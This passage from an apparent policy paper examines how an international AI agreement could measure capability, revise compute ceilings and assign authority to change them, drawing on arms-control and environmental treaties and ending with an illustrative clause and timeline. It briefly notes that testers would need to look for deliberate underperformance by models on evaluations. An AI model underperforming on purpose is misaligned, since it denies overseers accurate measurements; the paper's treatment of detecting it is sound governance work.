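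The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 in Kaplan's figures is more than a year and a half of progress, none of which a limit on loss would capture.

The score still depends somewhat on which tests are included. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, while Anthropic's version gives them 142.5 and 149. Anthropic calculated the score for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used for earlier models, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the other models' scores then shifted slightly. Small shifts do little harm on a chart, but they matter when a model is close to a legal limit.

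An average can also hide a specific danger. A model with a moderate overall score might be unusually good at finding security flaws, so an agreement that used an index would probably need separate limits for the most dangerous skills.

### What an international test-setter would need

An international body that set and ran the tests would need access to models before their release. It would measure loss on the model as it stood after pre-training, and capability on the finished model, with its tools and enough computing power to show what the model could do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable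 to that of the company's own risk teams. But a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so the agreement would have to guarantee access.

The body would have to keep the test secret from developers and protect their models from rivals. Its inspectors could run the test at the developer's site on a computer they controlled, which would keep the test from the developer without moving the model off site. The results would also be sensitive. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and governments would have even more reason to hide how capable their best military models were.

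METR's study, which took two and a half people 11 weeks (27.5 person-weeks), gives a rough idea of the staff required. Examining six developers four times a year at that rate would take 660 person-weeks, or about 15 full-time staff. They would answer only one question, with data that the company had largely collected already. Writing secret tests, looking for deliberate underperformance and guarding the material would take many more staff.

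The agreement would also need a rule for replacing tests. Before retiring a text, the body could measure the same models on the old and new versions. Suppose three models have losses of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 on the old text and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on the new one. Each fall of 0.04 on the old text corresponds to a fall of 0.05 on the new one, so a limit of 0.70 becomes 0.775. The new limit is uncertain because none of the three models has reached the old one. The rule would also have to cover a test that leaks before its replacement is ready. The old limit could stay in force while the body uses a reserve test.

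Governments could check this conversion but not the new text, which has to stay secret from developers in their countries. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could examine every entry in the Novichok proposals and dispute whether it belonged on the list. Under a capability limit, governments would have to accept the body's word that a new test was no stricter or looser than the last. They could publish each text after retiring it, which would expose a biased test, but only after the body had used it to decide which models developers could build.

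## Who could hold the authority in an AI agreement

An AI agreement that limits compute or capability would have to give someone the authority to change the limit. The table shows how existing treaties and laws, and one draft AI agreement, assign that authority.

| Case | Proposes | Assesses | Decides, and by which rule | Time taken | Legal force | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
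| Chemical weapons schedules | Any party | Director-General and Executive Council | No-objection rule; after an objection, Conference by two-thirds | 600 days (Novichoks) | Binds all parties | Old schedules stay |
| Wassenaar and nuclear suppliers' lists | Member governments | Groups of government experts | Plenary, by consensus | Yearly, then up to two years for national law | Politically binding | Old lists stay; willing members act alone |
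| Annexes to the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Nobody so far | Open group of experts | IAEA Board, by majority | Never used | Binds every state with a protocol | Annexes from the 1990s stay |
| ABM Treaty demarcation | Either side | Commission | Both sides, then the US Senate | Nearly four years to signature | Never took effect | Old text stays |
| New START technical changes | Either government | Commission | Both governments | In force on signature (2017 change) | Binding, but no change to substantive rights | Old text stays |
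| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Any party | Expert panels | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | At least 14 months | Binds all parties | Earlier schedule of cuts continues |
| 1961 drug convention | Any party or WHO | WHO committee | Commission, by majority | Five months (nitazenes) | Binds all parties | Old listing stays |
| EU AI Act threshold | Commission | Commission, after consulting experts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Never used; three to six months | EU law | 10^25 FLOP stays |
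| US limits on AI chips | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | 375 days to first revision | US law | One agency decides |
| November 2025 draft AI agreement | Director-General | Technical body | United States and China, by consensus | Immediate, for 30 days | Treaty duty, if adopted | Old ceiling returns |

In every case, governments or public authorities make the lasting decisions, and independent experts at most advise them. The Montreal Protocol is the only case where the limits keep tightening without a new agreement. The cases differ most in how often anyone uses the procedure. The drug schedules change almost yearly, while the IAEA annexes have never changed. Binding force alone doesn't explain this difference, since the drug schedules bind every party. WHO's committee regularly sends the drug commission proposals to vote on, but nobody does this for the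 IAEA Board.

### Why states delegate

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, use the word "delegation" whenever at least two states authorise an international body to decide or act. The body can consist of the states themselves, so this definition includes the pooled decisions that other scholars treat separately. Four of the eight kinds of authority they distinguish are relevant to changing a threshold:

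- Research and advice, which never bind anyone.
- Agenda-setting, the formal power to start proposals and to keep others from coming up.
- Regulatory authority, which fills gaps in existing obligations and includes changing annexes.
- Legislative authority, which creates or amends treaties.

Bradley and Kelley acknowledge that regulation can become so extensive that it amounts to legislation. If a compute ceiling is the agreement's main restriction, a tenfold cut changes the bargain itself, and a parliament could reasonably ask for a vote, even though the ceiling is a number in an annex and changing it looks like regulation.

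States delegate because a permanent body builds up expertise, makes their promises more credible and spares them from renegotiating every detail. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. States were more likely to give authority to an outside body when they faced uncertainty or enforcement problems, and when the parties were numerous and diverse. An AI agreement would involve great uncertainty and be difficult to enforce. But if only two governments had to agree, they would need an outside body less to coordinate them.

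States that delegate also give up some control, and they may have to accept policies they would not have chosen. Bradley and Kelley consider these drawbacks especially serious in security matters. The burden also differs between states. If the Dominican Republic and Iran accept the same nuclear restrictions, Iran gives up far more because the Dominican Republic has no interest in nuclear weapons. A compute ceiling would likewise restrict the United States and China more than countries that train no large models.

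### Objections from consent and accountability

One objection is that no new rule should bind a state that has not accepted it. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, explains that this principle has a practical benefit. A government is more likely to follow a rule that its parliament has reviewed and approved, which matters because no world police force can compel it to comply. But requiring consent lets states stay outside a treaty and benefit from the restraint of others. Binding states without their consent brings more of them under the rule, but those that lost the vote may disobey it.

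Defenders of majority decisions reply that states consented to the procedure when they joined. Helfer finds this inadequate because a government that dislikes a new rule can still refuse to comply. But he thinks majority rule need not reduce compliance where complying is in each state's own interest. The consent argument is stronger if the treaty sets a range within which a numerical limit can change, because legislators can then see, before they ratify, the strictest limit they might face.

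Negotiators rarely give up both consensus and ratification as safeguards. Helfer reports that treaties with majority voting usually require ratification, and that treaties without ratification usually require consensus. He draws on two other legal scholars, Jutta Brunnée and Edward Swaine. Brunnée considers ordinary treaty-making too slow for environmental problems. But she found only a handful of treaties besides the Montreal Protocol that allow comparable adjustments without an opt-out, and those require consensus. Swaine likewise found that few treaties let a large majority bind every party without ratification.

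In 2007, Helfer thought nobody had yet tested such procedures on fundamentally divided states. The 2020 cannabis vote did divide the drug commission, but it required very little of the losing side.

The accountability objection is that voters have less control at each step of delegation. They elect a legislature, which supervises a government, which helps to appoint an international body, which directs its staff. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, argues that international delegation creates a deeper democratic deficit than domestic delegation and makes it harder to keep the body to its task.

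*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, replies that American courts should not judge international delegation more strictly than domestic delegation. Congress may give power to an agency if it also gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted principles as vague as the "public interest", and between 1935 and the note's publication the Supreme Court did not strike down any law because its principle was too vague. The note also argues that refusing to delegate can leave a country unable to deal with global problems.

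A power to move one number within a fixed range would be much narrower than many domestic delegations. The note concedes, however, that a court might object to an unlimited power to amend a treaty. The appeals court in the methyl bromide case avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, and McGinnis interprets the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* as requiring a clear statement. American legislation for an AI agreement should therefore expressly give later changes to the ceiling the force of domestic law.

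### A council, a majority or a secretariat

A council of major powers would have the best chance of enforcing its decisions, because its members would control most of the advanced chips. It could also act quickly if they agreed. In September 2001, for example, the UN Security Council made the core of the terrorism-financing convention binding on every UN member, when only four countries had ratified it. The Security Council could in principle extend AI limits to states outside an agreement in the same way.

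Aarne and Petrie see vetoes as protection against abuse. If every major power must approve a change, the limits reflect agreement about the risks and cannot easily serve one group's political aims. But the most risk-tolerant member then determines how much risk everyone runs, and a larger council is likely to include a member who tolerates more risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of vetoes.

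If a qualified majority of all parties held the authority, a single state could not preserve an outdated ceiling. But the majority could target one state, for example by restricting a type of chip that only that state relies on, or by pressing it to share its technology. Major powers would therefore demand enough votes to protect themselves.

Suppose there are 100 votes, a change needs 67, and the United States and China each insist on 34. The other countries have the remaining 32. If only one of the two powers supports a change, it gets at most 66 votes and fails. If both support it, they have 68 votes and need nobody else. The result is always the same as in a council of the two powers with vetoes, even though every party votes.

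A secretariat with its own testers could notice an efficiency gain months before a yearly meeting of governments, and could use confidential data that companies would not show to rival states. However, its staff might come to want different things from the governments that created it, and those governments could respond by withholding money. Bradley and Kelley describe how the United States and Iran avoided this problem with their joint claims tribunal by funding it in advance. An AI agreement could do the same for its secretariat, which could then report unwelcome results without risking its budget. Neither leading power is likely to let the secretariat change the ceiling permanently, because governments strongly dislike delegating security decisions.

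### A formula

A formula could change the ceiling without a vote. The simplest kind is a schedule of cuts, like the one in the Montreal Protocol. A cut of 40 per cent every six months would almost exactly offset efficiency that doubles every eight months, because

0.6 × 2^(6/8) ≈ 1.01.

The weakness is that negotiators have to predict how quickly efficiency will double. After two years and four cuts, the ceiling would be 13 per cent of the original figure. If efficiency had doubled every 3.6 months, developers at the ceiling could build what had once required 13 times the original limit, compared with about 100 times under a fixed ceiling. If it had doubled only every 20 months, they could build only what had once required 30 per cent of the original limit, which is much stricter than the parties had intended.

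A formula could instead use measured efficiency, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. It would follow the evidence more closely, but whoever chose the tests would control the ceiling. A formula based on the largest recent training run might suit the EU's reporting duties but would not work for a ban. If the ceiling were set each year at a tenth of the previous year's largest run, for example, and everyone obeyed it, the ceiling would fall at least tenfold every year whether or not efficiency had improved.

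### The UN scientific panel as an adviser

States can easily accept an advisory panel because it takes no power from them, but they can also ignore its advice unless the agreement requires them to respond. The UN already has a candidate for this role.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" assessments that bring together existing research. It has 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel publishes an annual report and can add briefs on particular subjects. It covers only non-military AI and cannot set or enforce rules.

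In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, Euronews reported. The American delegation said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The panel has no such authority, but the statement suggests how the United States would respond to a proposal to give a UN body control over a ceiling.

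The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the UN (2026). In the preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep up with the growth of AI capabilities.

Under its current mandate, the panel could estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, since this is a question of fact. It probably could not recommend a new ceiling, which would be prescriptive. It also works from existing research, and companies keep much of the best evidence on training methods private. A ceiling would have to cover military training too. The panel reports annually, and if efficiency doubles every eight months, it rises about 2.8-fold between reports. The panel would therefore be more useful as an outside check on the agreement's own testers than as a replacement for them. The United States might reject it even in that role.

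### Deadlock loosens a compute ceiling

When negotiators cannot agree on a change to a list, keeping the old version is a partly neutral compromise, because the existing entries stay as strict as before. The chemical weapons schedules had a gap during the 600 days it took to add the Novichoks, but the controls on sarin and VX did not weaken.

A compute ceiling has no equivalent of the sarin entry, because rising efficiency loosens everything it restricts. At about 30.4 days to the month, 600 days are 19.7 months. With a doubling time of eight months, the ceiling loosens by

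2^(19.7/8) ≈ 5.5.

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then allow models that had required 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP when the procedure began. This figure depends heavily on the doubling time, as the next table shows for delays from the earlier cases.

| Delay | Doubling every 20 months | Every 8 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (emergency power in the November draft) | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
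| 360 days (chemical weapons procedure without an objection) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 600 days (Novichok listing) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 45 |
| Four years (correcting Wassenaar's intrusion software entry) | 5.3 | 64 | 10,000 |

A state that wants a looser ceiling can therefore get one by asking for more studies and letting time pass, without proposing anything or winning an argument. Even if nobody objected, the chemical weapons procedure would be too slow for an AI ceiling, because the ceiling would loosen almost threefold before a cut took effect.

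This calculation may overstate the problem for two reasons. If the agreement also restricts research on training methods, efficiency may rise more slowly than it does today. And if a threshold only determines which developers to supervise, as in the EU, deadlock makes the rule more burdensome rather than weaker. But if the threshold is part of a ban meant to hold capabilities down, deadlock favours whoever wants more capable models.

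Automatic cuts would give the advantage to states content with a low limit. If the ceiling fell too quickly, such a state could refuse to stop the cuts until it received something in return. Any default favors one side, so negotiators should choose the one whose mistakes they can correct. They can raise a ceiling that has fallen too far, but they cannot count on withdrawing a dangerous model once someone has trained and copied it.

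Aarne and Petrie discuss a harsher default for rules built into chips. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would stop working unless they received a new one. If the powers could not agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the old ones. But with only three powers, any two could threaten to withhold the extension unless the third made concessions. Alternatively, the chips could fall back on strict basic rules that allowed ordinary use but no frontier research. This would do less damage than a shutdown, but engineers would find it hard to build into early versions, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

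### Different rules for tightening and loosening

Negotiators could make it easier to lower the ceiling than to raise it, or the reverse. Suppose that either of two rival states can lower it alone, but both must agree to raise it. State A has just completed a training run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP under a ceiling of 10^24, and State B plans to do the same next month. If State A now lowers the ceiling to 5 × 10^23, it keeps its model, but State B has to cancel its run. A state with few chips could also lower the ceiling to take away its rival's advantage without restricting its own training. Both leading developers and countries trying to catch up with them would oppose such a rule.

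Under the reverse arrangement, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, rules can only become more permissive. States could join without fearing new burdens later. Aarne and Petrie think it might suit the period after a serious incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but do not know how large it is. Governments would first prohibit most large computations, then allow particular kinds as evidence showed them to be safe.

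However, governments could not respond if better algorithms made smaller computations dangerous, and a mistaken exception would be permanent. A state could wait for a sympathetic government elsewhere, obtain an exception and keep it after that government lost office. The countries most likely to object are those that build no frontier models but would suffer if another country's model caused a disaster.

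If one state could raise the limit alone, the state with the most chips would gain the most. A country that cannot assemble a large enough cluster would gain little from raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

These problems are easier to handle if the agreement distinguishes between restoring a limit and making it stricter. When efficiency has doubled, halving the ceiling leaves permitted capability where it was. The parties could allow such corrections through an easy procedure and require the agreement of both major powers for anything beyond them. States would then try to influence how efficiency is measured. A state that wanted a high ceiling could hide its best training methods from the testers, while one that wanted a low ceiling could push for the tests on which new methods look most impressive. The easy procedure should therefore limit the size of each correction.

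### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause combines several of these ideas. Its two-member Council and Director-General come from the November 2025 draft.

1. The Council may set the training ceiling anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and may update the rules for counting compute. Both members must agree. The ceiling starts at 10^24.
2. The ceiling falls by 40 per cent every 1 January and 1 July, but never below 10^23, unless the Council agrees on another figure.
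3. Either Council member, the Director-General or a third of the parties may propose a change. The Director-General publishes an evaluation within 30 days, with comments from an independent scientific panel. The Council has another 45 days to decide, and a new figure takes effect 15 days after that deadline.
4. If tests show that a new method achieves the same capability with half the compute or less, the Director-General may immediately lower the ceiling by the measured factor, up to a factor of five and within the range in paragraph 1. The cut lasts 90 days. Only the two Council members together can end it sooner, and the Director-General may not repeat it on the same evidence.
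5. If the Council has not agreed on a figure when an emergency cut expires, the next scheduled cut takes effect that day instead of on its usual date.
6. A decision to raise the ceiling, cancel a scheduled cut or leave any computation out of the count fails if a third of the parties object within 60 days.
7. States must ratify any change to the range, the schedule, the voting rules or the kinds of activity that the agreement restricts.

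Suppose the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2028. In August, the testers find a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute. The Director-General makes an emergency cut and proposes a lasting one, which one Council member refuses to accept.

| Date | Step | Ceiling, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Agreement enters into force | 10^24 |
| 1 July 2028 | Scheduled cut | 6 × 10^23 |
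| 10 August 2028 | Emergency cut by a factor of three | 2 × 10^23 |
| 9 September 2028 | Evaluation due | 2 × 10^23 |
| 24 October 2028 | Council's deadline passes without agreement | 2 × 10^23 |
| 8 November 2028 | Emergency cut expires; January's cut takes effect early | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 1 July 2029 | Scheduled cut | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| 1 January 2030 | Scheduled cut | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 1 July 2030 | Ceiling reaches the bottom of its range | 10^23 |

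The veto raises the ceiling to 1.8 times the emergency figure, but the next scheduled cut brings it almost back to that figure 235 days later, so the blocking state gains less than eight months. If the new method were the only advance since January, a run at the November ceiling would match a January run of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the original limit. Under a fixed ceiling of 10^24, a run at the limit would match a January run of 3 × 10^24. If other methods had also been doubling efficiency every eight months, the two figures would be 2.6 × 10^24 and 7.3 × 10^24. The clause therefore limits the loosening but does not prevent it.

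Neither power could stop the scheduled cuts alone, and even the two together could not raise the ceiling if a third of the parties objected. In return, neither would have to accept a permanent cut beyond the schedule it had ratified. A government that found the cuts intolerable could still withdraw.

The delegated power runs out on 1 July 2030, when the ceiling reaches the bottom of its range. Parliaments would have two and a half years to approve a new range, but the US Senate took almost six years to approve the Kigali Amendment. If efficiency were still doubling every eight months, the ceiling would loosen about 2.8-fold for each year they were late.
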